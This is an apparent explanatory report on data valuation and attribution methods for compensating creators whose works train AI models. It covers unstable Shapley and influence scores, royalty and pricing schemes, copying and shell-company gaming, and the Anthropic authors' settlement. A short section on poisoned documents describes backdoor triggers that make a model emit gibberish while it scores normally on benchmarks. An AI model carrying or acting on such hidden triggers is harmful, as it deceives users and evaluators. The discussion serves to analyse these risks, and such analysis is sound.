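Even with training randomness under control, the values depend on how the data was prepared. In *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) took nine complete tables, covering subjects such as credit, diabetes and software defects, and removed 1%, 10% or 30% of the data. They then repaired the tables in 12 ways, from simple methods such as deleting every row with a gap or inserting the column's average to predicting the missing entries from the remaining ones. They trained classifiers on the repaired tables and computed leave-one-out values, Banzhaf values and two approximations of the Shapley value.

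One comparison computed Shapley values for a table about contraceptive choice after either deleting the incomplete columns or predicting the missing entries. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.32, which means that about a third of all pairs of records switched order. Some of this may be sampling error, and deleting a column removes information from every record. But leave-one-out values, which don't require sampling orderings of the records, also changed considerably, even for records with no gaps. Banzhaf rankings changed too, since they resist noise in training but not the differences between two repaired datasets.

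The values also tended to be lower for groups with few records. In a table of climate simulations, 91.3% had succeeded, and the failures had lower Shapley values. In the contraception table, records of the few women with many children often had lower values. When Naggita and LaChance removed low-valued records from a German credit dataset, the balance between women and men tended to get worse. Small groups probably get lower values because accuracy counts every test case equally, so records that help only with a small group can't raise it much. A version of the Shapley value that treats classes separately largely closed the gap between successes and failures, but it could still produce gaps between other groups.

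Naggita and LaChance conclude that these values, used simply, are unsuitable for fair compensation. They also warn that a buyer who controls the processing could adjust prices at the owners' expense. The study covers only tables, but language model developers make similar decisions when they remove duplicates, filter pages and cut documents into sequences.

### Whoever chooses the test

The developer usually also chooses the validation set, the questions that determine the model's score. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept the training data and the model fixed and added random noise to the validation questions. They used a classifier that looks up the five nearest training examples, and tested it on artificial data and six real datasets, including one of newsgroup posts. As the noise increased, the Shapley values moved toward zero and fewer were positive.

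Suppose a classifier gives each question the label of its single nearest training example, and the examples are valued with the exact formula for this classifier. There are two training examples, one labeled "pump" and one labeled "valve", and two validation questions, each closest to the example with the right label. Each example gets a value of 1 for the question closest to it and 0 for the other. If noise moves both questions across the midpoint, each is closer to the wrong example. On the pump question, the valve example then gets −1/2 because adding it to the pump example makes the classifier wrong, and the pump example gets 1/2 because it still produces the right label when the valve example is absent. On the valve question, the two values are swapped. Each example's total falls from 1 to 0, although neither example has changed.

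Noise can easily push a question near the boundary between two classes to the other side. Shen and colleagues found that noise in such questions mainly makes positive and negative contributions cancel, which narrows the range of values. When a question is farther from the boundary, noise doesn't change the classifier's answer, but it does change which neighbors get credit and leaves fewer examples with a positive total.

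Part of this result follows from the efficiency axiom, because the average value has to fall if noise lowers the model's score. Each author's share of a fixed fund would stay the same if every value shrank by the same percentage, but the values shrink unevenly, so the shares change. Shen and colleagues propose rescaling the noisy values to restore the spread and the share of positive values found with clean questions. But the correction matches those two statistics largely because it is designed to, and a developer who already has clean questions wouldn't need it.

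Someone who wants to shift payments can change the test questions, which is simpler than adding noise. Because the values are additive, each test question contributes separately to a document's total. If the pump manual helps with only one question in a thousand, adding a second question of the same kind doubles its total, while dropping the original one instead reduces it to zero. Either version of the test could pass for a reasonable sample of what users ask.

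The values also depend on how the model's answers are graded. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) valued eight datasets twice, using two standard measures of a classifier as the utility function. The first was accuracy, and the second was the F1-score, which concentrates on how well the classifier finds one class. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings for four of the datasets.

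| Dataset | Shapley values | Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, the two Shapley rankings put nearly three quarters of all pairs in opposite orders. Banzhaf rankings agreed more closely on seven of the eight datasets, all except Pol. The standard errors over five repetitions were 0.04 or less, so more sampling wouldn't have removed the disagreement.

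A less visible choice is how to score subsets of the data that are too small to train a useful model. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) describes a regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. Ordinary regression has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records, but calculating the Shapley value requires a score for those subsets too. Adding a record to subsets of that size accounts for a tenth of the weight in its value. An analyst could use another kind of regression for small subsets or treat them as having no model at all. One software package ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

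The repair assistant shows how much this can matter. It was trained on two copies of a chapter, A and A′, and a table of part codes, C. Their Shapley values were 36.7, 36.7 and 26.7. If the developer decides that one document is too little to train on and gives every single-document model a score of zero, the values become 26.7, 26.7 and 46.7. C goes from the least valuable document to the most valuable, even though the finished assistant is the same. The share of a \$1,000 fund that goes to C's author would rise from \$267 to \$467.

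Diehl and Wilson show that a biased valuator can, with little computation, search the defensible utility functions for one that favors chosen contributors. Even an honest valuator has no principle for choosing among those functions.

### Different methods, different rankings

Two developers who agree on the data and the test can still choose different attribution methods. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and shared words.

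Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Methods within a family agreed more, though often only moderately. This pattern was largely the same across models, so it doesn't appear to be specific to one setup.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods came from the same family. Some pairs of methods did well on this test even though their full rankings hardly correlated, which the researchers interpret as agreement on the relative importance of documents. That interpretation seems too generous, because the test fits a separate slope for each question and the slope can be negative.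 A method that ranks documents in exactly the reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor, even though using it to set payments would give the most money to the documents the other method ranks lowest.

Disagreement would matter less if one method were clearly best. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, built a benchmark that judges methods by how useful they are in three applications:

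- Selecting training data. A model trains on the documents a method selects and then takes standard tests.
- Finding unsafe examples. The researchers hid fewer than 100 of them among 10,000 harmless ones.
- Tracing facts. The method has to find the training examples that support a model's statement, including in a version with altered wording, so that matching words isn't enough.

No method was best on every task, and simple alternatives that don't estimate influence, such as a language model that classifies text, sometimes did as well or better. Results also depended on the design of the task. When Jiao and colleagues added examples in which a model safely refuses a harmful request, the methods became much worse at picking out the unsafe examples, which look similar.

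A benchmark of this kind can help a developer choose a filter, because the developer can observe whether the filtering worked. But it can't establish which method gives authors their correct shares, because nobody knows what those shares are. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make about influence.

### The largest values are the hardest to estimate

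Heavy tails make the statistical problem worse. If influence roughly follows a power law, a few documents account for much of the money, so errors in their values matter most. These values are also the most likely to depend on rare events.

Suppose a document makes a large contribution in one order out of a thousand, when the other documents it depends on are already included, and none in the rest. After 1,000 sampled orders, there is a 37% chance that its estimated value is zero and a 26% chance that the estimate is at least twice the true value. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 100,000 orders. For a document that contributes the same small amount in every order, one order is enough. The number of orders that is ample for ordinary documents can therefore be far too small for the few that matter most.

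The highest estimates in a noisy ranking tend to be too high, so authors at the top are paid partly for luck. If 10,000 documents had the same true value and their estimates had normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would be nearly four standard errors too high.

Averages can also miss influence. In the Llama experiment, Panda and colleagues examined a subtly biased story about Biden's childhood. LESS gave it a score of 0.04 because average gradient alignment was nearly the same in batches with and without the story. At a few points in training, however, alignment was unusually high in only one of the two sets of batches. f-INE detected these rare high values and gave the story a score of 2.64.

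A few very large values also make privacy harder to protect. A published value can reveal that someone's record was in the training data, especially if the record was unusual. Differential privacy, the standard formal protection, adds enough random noise that the output would be almost as likely if any single record were different. Fu and colleagues estimated the influence of 100 training images on one test image and found that most scores were close to zero, while a few were larger by several orders of magnitude. Capping the scores at a low level would erase the differences among these outliers, but with a high cap, the noise needed to protect them would overwhelm all the other scores.

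Another experiment measured how much the Shapley values changed when one label was flipped in a small set of digit images. The largest change in any value was four to five times the average size of a value with common sampling methods, and more than 100 times with the crudest method. These methods all estimate the same quantity, so much of the larger figure must be estimation error.

Fu and colleagues also trained an image classifier with and without privacy noise and compared the 100 most influential examples for each test image. The two lists shared 46% to 52% of their entries under one method and 39% to 41% under another. Stronger privacy protection hardly lowered the overlap further. Perhaps any disturbance to training would have changed the lists about as much.

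### Averaging, intervals and documentation

Averaging over training runs reduces the noise from randomness, but measuring small effects this way is expensive. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and a document adds 0.01 points. To make that gain twice its standard error, a developer would have to train about 3,200 models with the document and 3,200 without it.

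Averaging a document's value over several training runs is useful for planning the next model. It is the wrong measure for an author who asks how much their document affected one existing chatbot, because that effect depends partly on chance events in the chatbot's own training run, which the average removes.

Grouping documents by owner can also make the values more stable. If an owner has 10,000 similar documents and the errors in their values are independent, the relative error of the total is one hundredth that of a single document. The improvement is much smaller if one document accounts for most of the owner's value, or if a shared choice, such as the validation set, shifts all the values together.

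Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, work out how to report uncertainty for owners. Their example is a data market in which each hospital provides a random batch of 500 patient records whenever a developer asks for data. A hospital's Shapley value then depends on which records happen to be in the batches. Let $\phi$ be its exact value for one set of batches, and $\hat\phi$ an estimate from $m$ random orders of the hospitals. The variance of the estimate has two parts:

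$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) = \mathrm{Var}(\phi) + \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_{\text{order}}\right].$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{order}}$ is the variance of the hospital's contribution from one order to another. Sampling more orders shrinks its term. No amount of computing by the market operator reduces the other term, $\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$, because batches differ in value. Drawing more batches makes the estimate of the hospital's average value more precise, but it doesn't make the value of individual batches less variable.

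In a small numerical example, Jia and Pei value three owners in two rounds. The values are 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 in one round and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 in the other. The third owner has the highest average, but the second would be paid the most if payment depended on the second round alone. Reporting a confidence interval would show everyone that two rounds can't settle the ranking. Heavy tails make these intervals less reliable, though, because the precision of a variance estimate depends on the fourth power of deviations from the average. If the valuable records rarely appear in a batch, the interval may be badly wrong.

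An interval covers only the sources of variation that the analyst allowed to vary. For choices such as the utility function, a developer can instead report how far each value moves across the reasonable options, which is the range that Diehl and Wilson define. Tamine and colleagues offer a cheap way to do this when the goal is a mixture of two others, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Additivity means that

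$$\phi_i(\nu U_1 + (1-\nu)U_2) = \nu\,\phi_i(U_1) + (1-\nu)\,\phi_i(U_2),$$

so a developer can value the documents once for each goal and then calculate the ranking for every weight $\nu$ without more training. If the ranking hardly changes, the choice of weight doesn't matter much. If it changes a lot, the developer knows that the values depend on a judgment about priorities, but still has to make that judgment.

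Naggita and LaChance propose a documentation card, the DValCard, that records the data, its preparation, the valuation method, the performance measure, the resulting values and the intended use. Their sample card covers 1,600 handwritten digits, about 160 of each. The highest-valued 80% included only about three 5s, and the card includes advice against using those values to select training data. Such a card would let an author see that a different choice might have led to a different payment, but not which choice was right. The researchers acknowledge that it may be hard to get companies to adopt the cards or to enforce their use.

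Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers and tabular datasets with at most a few thousand rows. The experiments on language models include models with up to 8 billion parameters, but they cover only fine-tuning or brief additional training. None repeated the full pretraining of a large model to see whether its documents kept their values. At that scale, the values could be less stable because each document has a smaller effect, or more stable if large models' scores vary less from run to run. In either case, the values would still depend on the choice of test.

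## Should payment follow measured influence?

An author whose article improved a commercial model has a reasonable claim to some of the model's earnings, and a stronger claim than an author whose article changed nothing. Choe and colleagues suggest data valuation because people who supply training data often get no credit. Paying by contribution would also reward sellers for producing data the model lacks. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and Li, 2026) describes markets that instead price data mainly by the number of records, which rewards sellers for producing more of them.

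Payment can't change what people have already written, so the main reason to pay for most existing web pages is fairness. Fairness and incentives can call for different payments. Suppose two companies could each write the same repair guide at a cost of \$40. One guide would be worth \$100 to a developer, and a second would add nothing. The Shapley value gives each company \$50, which seems fair if both guides already exist. But if neither exists yet, the prospect of \$50 gives both companies a reason to write one, and they spend \$80 on work that one could have done for \$40. Leave-one-out payments would discourage the second company from writing a guide, but if both guides already existed, neither company would get anything.

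### Sharing royalties by Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose that developers share revenue with copyright owners in return for permission to train on their works. The players are owners, each with a collection of works. For an output $x$ that a user pays for, the utility of a group of owners $S$ is

$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)}.$$

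Here $p_S(x)$ is the probability that a model trained on the group's works and public-domain data produces $x$, and $p_\emptyset(x)$ is the same probability for a model trained only on the public-domain data. The scheme computes each owner's Shapley value $\phi_i$, replaces negative values with zero, and pays owner $i$ the fraction $\phi_i / \sum_j \phi_j$ of the owners' money.

Suppose A's works alone make an output 100 times as likely, B's alone make it 10 times as likely, and both together make it 10,000 times as likely. With base-10 logarithms, the utilities are 2, 1 and 4. A adds 2 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 2.5. B's value, calculated the same way, is 1.5. A therefore gets 62.5% of the money and B gets 37.5%.

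Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on four painters, four brands' logos and five collections of text. For the text, they pretrained a model with 410 million parameters on general web pages and fine-tuned it on different combinations of the five collections, treating each as one owner's property. When the output was a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and the collection of medical papers also had a high value. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and proceedings of the European Parliament, many of them not in English, had a negative value. For pictures, the largest shares went to the painter or brand whose style the picture resembled. The scheme can therefore pick out a relevant source among four or five very different ones, which is much easier than dividing money among a thousand publishers of similar articles.

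The experiments also revealed a problem with paying by shares. When the model drew logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which none of the four owners had supplied, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues regard this as appropriate because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But the four owners together would still get all the money set aside for owners, even though they contributed almost nothing to the logos. For a set of math problems, only Wikipedia had a clearly positive value, so it would get nearly all the money, however small that value was. To avoid this, the total paid to owners would have to depend on how much they contributed to each output.

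One extension sets the developer's share by adding the developer as a player without whom no group can produce anything. If the owners' contributions simply add up, the developer gets half. If their works overlap, the developer gets more, as it did for the repair assistant.

The scheme assumes that owners are honest about what they submit. Wang and colleagues expect it to work best with a few owners, because a small source would earn little and its payment would be noisy. A service with millions of outputs a day could value a random sample of them and scale up the results.

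### Letting buyers and sellers set the price

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, use data valuation to set a price before the developer trains on the data. They are mainly concerned with annotators, who write or label training examples, often for low pay. Their model of the market works as follows:

1. A valuation method estimates how much each dataset would improve each developer's model, and everyone sees the scores.
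2. Each seller sets a price, anticipating which developers would still buy.
3. Each developer chooses the datasets that give the most utility after subtracting their prices, within a budget.

The most a developer will pay for a dataset is the lesser of the value it adds to the developer's best alternative purchase and the money left in the budget. Zhang and colleagues prove that the seller's most profitable price, which they call the fairshare price, always equals the maximum one of the buyers will pay. If one developer would pay up to \$100 and another up to \$60, the seller earns more by charging \$60 and selling the same dataset to both. If the second would pay only \$40, the seller earns more by charging \$100 and selling only to the first.

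A developer has a reason to pay the fairshare price instead of demanding a discount because, in the model, underpaid sellers tend to leave and never return. In the simulations, a seller who gets half the fairshare price has a 50% chance of staying for the next round. In one example, a single seller's data is worth 2 in every round to a developer with a budget of 1, and the fairshare price is 1. Each round's gains count for 5% less than the previous round's. With the same 50% chance of staying at half price, always paying the full price gives the developer a total gain of 20. Always paying half gives 1.5 instead of 1 in the first round, but only about 2.9 in total.

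This conclusion depends on the budget. If the developer in the example had a budget of 2, the seller would charge 2, and the developer would gain nothing from paying the full price. The developer would do better to underpay and lose the seller. The paper's theorem excludes this case by requiring a minimum level of patience. When the gain at full price is zero, no buyer who discounts the future can meet that minimum.

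A larger simulation had two developers buy data from ten sellers over 100 rounds. The data came from real question sets, including medical exams, and the developers used small open models. Fairshare prices gave sellers the highest total profit and the richer developer the highest long-run gain, but the poorer developer did worse at first than under lower prices. However, the simulation's rules made underpaid sellers leave, so the result doesn't show how real annotators would respond. Authors of existing web pages can't leave the market this way if the developer already has their text.

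The prices would also be only as accurate as the influence estimates behind them. Zhang and colleagues compared a fast influence score with the measured effect of training on each example for one step, and found correlations of 0.54 for math questions and 0.42 for physical reasoning. A single step is also a limited measure of what an example contributes to a finished model.

### A million-dollar fund

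To see what paying by influence could mean for individual authors, suppose a fund of \$1 million covers 1,000 works. Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence on an answer. Applied to works instead of sequences, those figures give the following payments:

| Share of influence held by the top 1% | Each of the top 10 works | Each of the other 990 |
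|---|---|---|
| 1% (all works equal) | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
| 12% | \$12,000 | about \$889 |
| 52% | \$52,000 | about \$485 |

The 12% and 52% figures are for single answers, and payments from a fund that covers many uses may be less concentrated. Suppose a \$1 million fund covers 1,000 works, people ask 100 kinds of question equally often, and each kind has its own ten top works with 52% of the influence. Each work would get \$520 from the one kind of question where it is at the top and \$480 from the other 99, for a total of \$1,000. If the same ten works were at the top every time, each would get \$52,000. We can't tell from the figures for single answers where a commercial chatbot would fall between these extremes.

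Many people might prefer a compromise. In de Clippel and Rozen's experiments, the average division gave a weight of about 37% to the Shapley value and 63% to an equal split. A fund that used the same weights, with influence in place of the Shapley value, would pay about \$19,870 for each of the top ten works and about \$809 for each of the others, even in the most concentrated case.

Measuring influence also costs money. Choe and colleagues estimate that one training pass through a language model's pretraining data often costs more than \$1 million, which would use up the whole fund.

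### Documents that make the model worse

A document can change a model a great deal and still be worthless or harmful. The 250 poisoned documents that caused models to produce gibberish had a large joint influence, so a scheme that paid for any influence would reward whoever wrote them. The natural alternative is to pay for value, with a negative score for a document that lowers the model's performance.

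This works only if the performance test detects the harm. A poisoned model can behave normally until someone enters the trigger phrase. Hu and colleagues found that models with a planted behavior scored almost the same as clean ones on general benchmarks. A poisoned document could therefore have a value near zero, or a positive one if the rest of its text is useful.

Shapley royalties can also reward documents that make a model worse, because their utility function measures how likely an output is, not how good it is. If a user enters the trigger phrase and gets gibberish, the owner of the poisoned documents would get most of the royalty, because those documents made the gibberish far more likely. Wang and colleagues define the utility for content that the user has chosen. That would help if people paid only for outputs they kept, but chatbot companies usually charge by subscription or by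 the amount of text.

Replacing negative values with zero also means that an owner whose works help with some outputs and hurt others is paid for the help but not charged for the harm. The rule also pays owners for noise in the estimates. If the estimates for a worthless document follow a bell curve centered on zero, replacing the negative ones with zero raises their average to about 0.4 standard deviations. With enough worthless documents, much of the fund could go to their owners. The developer could reduce both effects by adding up each owner's positive and negative values over a year before applying the rule. Letting the total stay negative would mean billing owners for harm to a model, which is hard to justify if they never agreed to the use of their works in training.

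### Documents that are easy to replace

Influence also differs from bargaining power. Suppose 99 publishers have equivalent articles about the moon, and any one article would make a model worth \$100 more. The Shapley value gives each publisher about \$1.01. In an ordinary market, the publishers would undercut one another until the price fell close to the cost of supplying an existing article, which is almost nothing.

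If the developer is also a player, the Shapley value gives the developer \$99 and each publisher about one cent. If the publishers acted as a single player, they would get \$50 in total. The payments therefore depend heavily on who counts as a player, even though each article's effect on the model stays the same.

Fairshare prices are closer to the market outcome, because a developer would pay no more for a dataset than an equivalent one costs. The pump manual, by contrast, matters for so few questions that its share of a general fund would be tiny, but a developer who needed it might pay almost as much as it would cost to replace.

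Supporters of paying by influence could reply that competition among publishers doesn't make their contribution small. The model needed at least one of the articles, and if every writer expects the price to fall to zero, perhaps nobody will write the next one. Paying by influence would give authors money they couldn't get by bargaining individually. This is a reasonable argument about fairness, but a developer with 99 willing suppliers has no reason to agree to such payments, so they would probably require a law or collective bargaining.

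### Facts, styles and protected text

Copyright generally protects the way an author expresses something, but not the underlying facts, methods or style. Influence scores don't separate expression from the rest. The model may learn only part numbers and bolt settings from the pump manual, and a technician could restate those in new words with the same benefit to the model. Research on fact tracing found that some influential documents don't contain the fact that the model states. In the experiment with painters, royalties followed similarity of style.

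This matters less if the payment comes from a contract, as Wang and colleagues propose, because a publisher that controls access to its archive can charge for facts as well as sentences. But if the payment is meant to compensate authors for the use of protected expression, removing the whole work measures the wrong thing, because it also removes the information. A better test would be to replace the work with a paraphrase that contains the same information, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. The difference might be close to zero for a repair manual and could be much larger for a novel.

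### Copies and shell companies

Payment also gives owners a reason to manipulate the measurement. Suppose two owners have equivalent works, and either one is enough for a gain worth \$100. Each work has a Shapley value of \$50. If one owner submits a second copy under another name, the three interchangeable works are worth about \$33 each, and that owner gets about \$67. With ten copies in total, the same owner would get about \$91.

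Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that copying a work never reduces its owner's total Shapley value under certain conditions. The result requires that each work adds less when more works are already present, and that a copy adds nothing once the original is present. As the number of copies grows, the owner's total approaches what the original would be worth with no other works present.

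They also show that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out value don't reward copying under these conditions. A third option, their Robust Shapley value, reduces the weight of small groups, in which a copy is more likely to appear without the original. Their formulas give these payments in the example:

| Rule | Each owner before copying | Copier afterward | Other owner afterward | Unpaid afterward |
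|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | \$50 | \$66.70 | \$33.30 | \$0 |
| Banzhaf | \$50 | \$50 | \$25 | \$25 |
| Robust Shapley | \$50 | \$33.30 | \$16.70 | \$50 |
| Leave-one-out | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 | \$100 |

The copier no longer gains under the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values, but the honest owner loses even more than under the ordinary Shapley value. A company could therefore copy a competitor's data to reduce that competitor's income. These rules also cannot distinguish a copy from an equivalent work that someone else wrote independently, so honest authors can lose income even when no one has copied them.

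The rules resist copying by leaving money unpaid, so they are unsuitable for dividing a fixed fund. If the fund scales the Banzhaf payments up to total \$100, the copier gets \$66.70 and the other owner gets \$33.30, as under the Shapley value. The same happens with the Robust Shapley value. Wang and colleagues point out that existing results on copying concern the values themselves, not the ratios that a royalty scheme pays out. A ranking is enough for finding bad data, as *Data Banzhaf* notes, but a royalty fund has to pay actual amounts.

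The two conditions may not hold for language models either. Repeating a text can change what a model learns, as happened when Paulo and colleagues repeated a small set of bad advice many times. Returns don't always diminish, since the 250th poisoned document can matter far more than the first.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* raises the problem of people who only copy from others. In the example, an outsider could raise their payment under the Banzhaf value from nothing to \$25 by copying one of the two works. Removing duplicates before valuing the data would help, but the developer would still have to find out who wrote the original, and a copier could change the wording. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an earlier proposal to reduce the Shapley values of similar data. This would lower payments for some altered copies, but it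 would also lower payments to authors who independently wrote about the same subject.

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) reports that imperceptible changes to data, without any copying, could raise a contributor's compensation to between 185% and 643% of its original level.

An owner can also increase its value by splitting its data among several companies, which *Faithful Group Shapley Value* calls a shell company attack. Suppose two owners have two similar articles each, and a model scores 60, 85, 95 and 100 with one, two, three and four articles. If each owner counts as one player, each has a value of 50. If one owner registers its two articles under separate companies, there are three players. The other owner then adds 85 points when its articles are added first, 35 when they are added second and 15 when they are added last. Its value is the average, 45, which leaves 55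 for the owner who split its data.

The paper demonstrated this with Shapley royalties for an image generator. When Google's and Sprite's logos were each split into two groups, both brands received larger shares than Vodafone of the royalties for a generated Vodafone logo. Valuing each item separately and adding up an owner's values prevents this attack, because each article in the example is worth 25 however the owners group them. But this takes far more computation, and even the paper's fast approximation requires training a number of models that grows slightly faster than the number of documents. The paper leaves copying as an open problem.

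### Unpredictable income

Authors would also have trouble predicting their income, since scores vary with chance and with the developer's choices. As an extreme case, suppose the top ten works get 52% of the million-dollar fund, but which ten they are is random each year. Each author has a 1% chance of \$52,000 in any year and otherwise gets \$485. Over ten years, about 90% of authors would never reach the top ten.

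Grouping works by owner makes payments steadier. Wang and colleagues argue that randomness in training has little effect when each owner supplies a whole collection. This would help a publisher with thousands of works but not a novelist with three books. An authors' society could steady its members' incomes by pooling their royalties and dividing them equally, but payments would then no longer follow individual influence.

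Pooling doesn't help if the developer changes the test or the valuation method in a way that shifts a whole group's scores. A contract could fix both for several years and let an auditor check the calculations. That would make the income more predictable, though the scores would not necessarily be more accurate.

### Where paying by influence could work

Influence-based payment is most practical for data that a developer commissions for fine-tuning, such as medical questions or worked math problems from a few suppliers. The developer knows who supplied each example, and both sides can agree on a purpose and a test before the work begins. Unlike the author of an old web page, suppliers can refuse a bad offer. Retraining is also affordable. With ten suppliers, a developer needs 11 training runs to calculate every leave-one-out value, or 1,023 for exact Shapley values, plus repetitions to reduce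 noise.

Xu and colleagues recommend leave-one-out comparisons between whole sources. In their tests on instruction following, mathematical reasoning and code summarization, this approach ranked sources more accurately than the alternatives. But they measured this with a simple logistic regression classifier instead of a language model. They estimate values for a larger model by multiplying every source's score by the same factor, which assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on the model's size.

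A sensible contract might combine a fixed fee with a bonus for measured improvement. The fee would protect a supplier whose good data overlaps with someone else's and therefore has a leave-one-out value near zero. Basing the bonus on the supplier's whole dataset would make sense, because Paulo and colleagues found that individual fine-tuning examples can be largely interchangeable. The test questions should stay hidden from suppliers, who could otherwise write data to match them, and the developer shouldn't be able to change them after delivery.

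A few large archives could plausibly be the next case for payment based on measured influence. A developer could train on them in a separate stage after general pretraining, as Wang and colleagues did with five text collections, and then repeat only that stage to value them. The values would cover only what each archive added at that stage.

The millions of people whose pages went into general pretraining are much harder to pay according to measured influence. The developer may not know who they are, and the effect of a single page is usually too small to measure reliably. Levies and settlements can fund payments to them without anyone having to value each document separately.

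## How can creators be paid without measuring influence?

AI companies can pay creators without measuring how each document influenced a model. Authors have already won a settlement that pays a flat sum per book, and publishers have signed licenses with developers. A levy on AI revenue and a rule requiring AI companies to cover creators' lost profits are still proposals.

| Scheme | Trigger for payment | Who pays | Basis for shares | Who gets nothing |
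|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' settlement | Past downloading of pirated books | Anthropic | Equal sum per claimed book | Owners of unregistered books and of anything that isn't a book |
| Negotiated license | A signed contract | The developer that signs it | Bargaining | Anyone too small to be worth a contract |
| Levy | Commercial sale of AI services | Every company that sells them | Rules of a central fund | Depends on the rules; in India's version, anyone who doesn't register |
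| Liability for lost profits | A fall in a creator's profits | The AI provider | Size of the proven loss | Creators with no loss, or no proof of one |

### A flat sum per book

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued because the company had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The case ended in the largest copyright class action settlement in history. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated July 20, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a \$1.5 billion fund for 482,460 listed works. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%, and each claimed work gets an equal share. After lawyers' fees of \$101.6 million and other costs, that share is about \$3,127, according to a calculation in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The author and the publisher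 normally split it equally if their contract is still in force and both file a claim.

The amount reflects copyright law and the risks of a trial, and is the same for a famous novel as for an out-of-print handbook. Courts most often award \$750 per work, the usual legal minimum, but can award up to \$150,000 for willful infringement. The court accepted about \$3,000 because the authors might have lost at trial or faced years of appeals.

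The pirated files may not have influenced any publicly available Claude model, since Anthropic told the court that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of its commercially released language models. A book could still have influenced Claude through a copy that Anthropic bought, but JURIST's *Judge approves record \$1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that an earlier ruling in the case allowed training on legally purchased books. The settlement therefore compensates owners for the pirated copies, not for their books' influence on a model.

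In return, owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to August 25, 2025. They kept any claims about its later conduct or its models' output, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of \$1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Anthropic did not buy a license for future training.

Only books that met strict conditions qualified for the equal payment. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. One author quoted by Writer Beware had five books with the same publisher, which had registered only two of them. The other three earned nothing, and the publisher still gets half the money for the two it registered. Owners of excluded books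 can sue separately, but few could afford to sue over a single book.

Large publishers do well because they own many titles. Bloomsbury has 14,087 on the list, which would bring it about \$21 million at \$1,500 each.

The main advantage of a flat sum is simplicity. The court expected administration to cost about \$15 million, or 1% of the fund, and nobody had to evaluate any book's effect on a model. Some objectors asked for additional terms, such as source attribution in Anthropic's outputs and new licensing schemes, but the court ruled that these went beyond the settlement. Anthropic is paying in installments until September 2027. By early September 2026, lawyers outside the authors' appointed team had filed two appeals over fees, and a class member had filed a third that could delay payments.

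### What a license pays for

Unlike the settlement, a negotiated license lets authors and publishers refuse a deal. The license's price depends on what each side could do without one. A publisher can withhold its archive or sue, and a developer can look for other text or risk losing in court.

Developers rarely publish their terms, but some have become known. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors \$2,500 per book for a three-year license on selected nonfiction titles, half of the \$5,000 an AI company was paying for each. The same year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than \$250 million over five years. The HarperCollins price is another flat sum per work. The News Corp price covers the whole company's journalism, including new articles, and can't be used to work out what any one article is worth.

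Small rightholders do badly because a contract costs about as much to negotiate for twenty pages as for a million. Suppose that cost is \$5,000 and each page is worth \$1 to the developer. Licensing an archive of a million pages is then worthwhile, but a blogger's twenty pages are worth only \$20, far less than the cost of negotiating for them. Large owners can also credibly threaten to sue. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a proposal from a European policy organization, argues that licensing happens mainly between the largest developers and the largest rightholders, and leaves out smaller companies on both sides.

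A contract also can't bind a company that won't sign it. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model project, uses only licensed material. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* calls the project's arrangement a levy by contract and points out that the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make such a system worthwhile, would never join voluntarily.

Some licensing services promise to pay by attribution. Gist, a search service ProRata launched in 2024, offers publishers half of its revenue, divided according to how much their articles contributed to each answer. The payments depend on which articles Gist retrieves when a user asks a question, not on the pretraining data. A publisher whose archive greatly influenced the model during pretraining gets nothing if Gist doesn't retrieve its articles.

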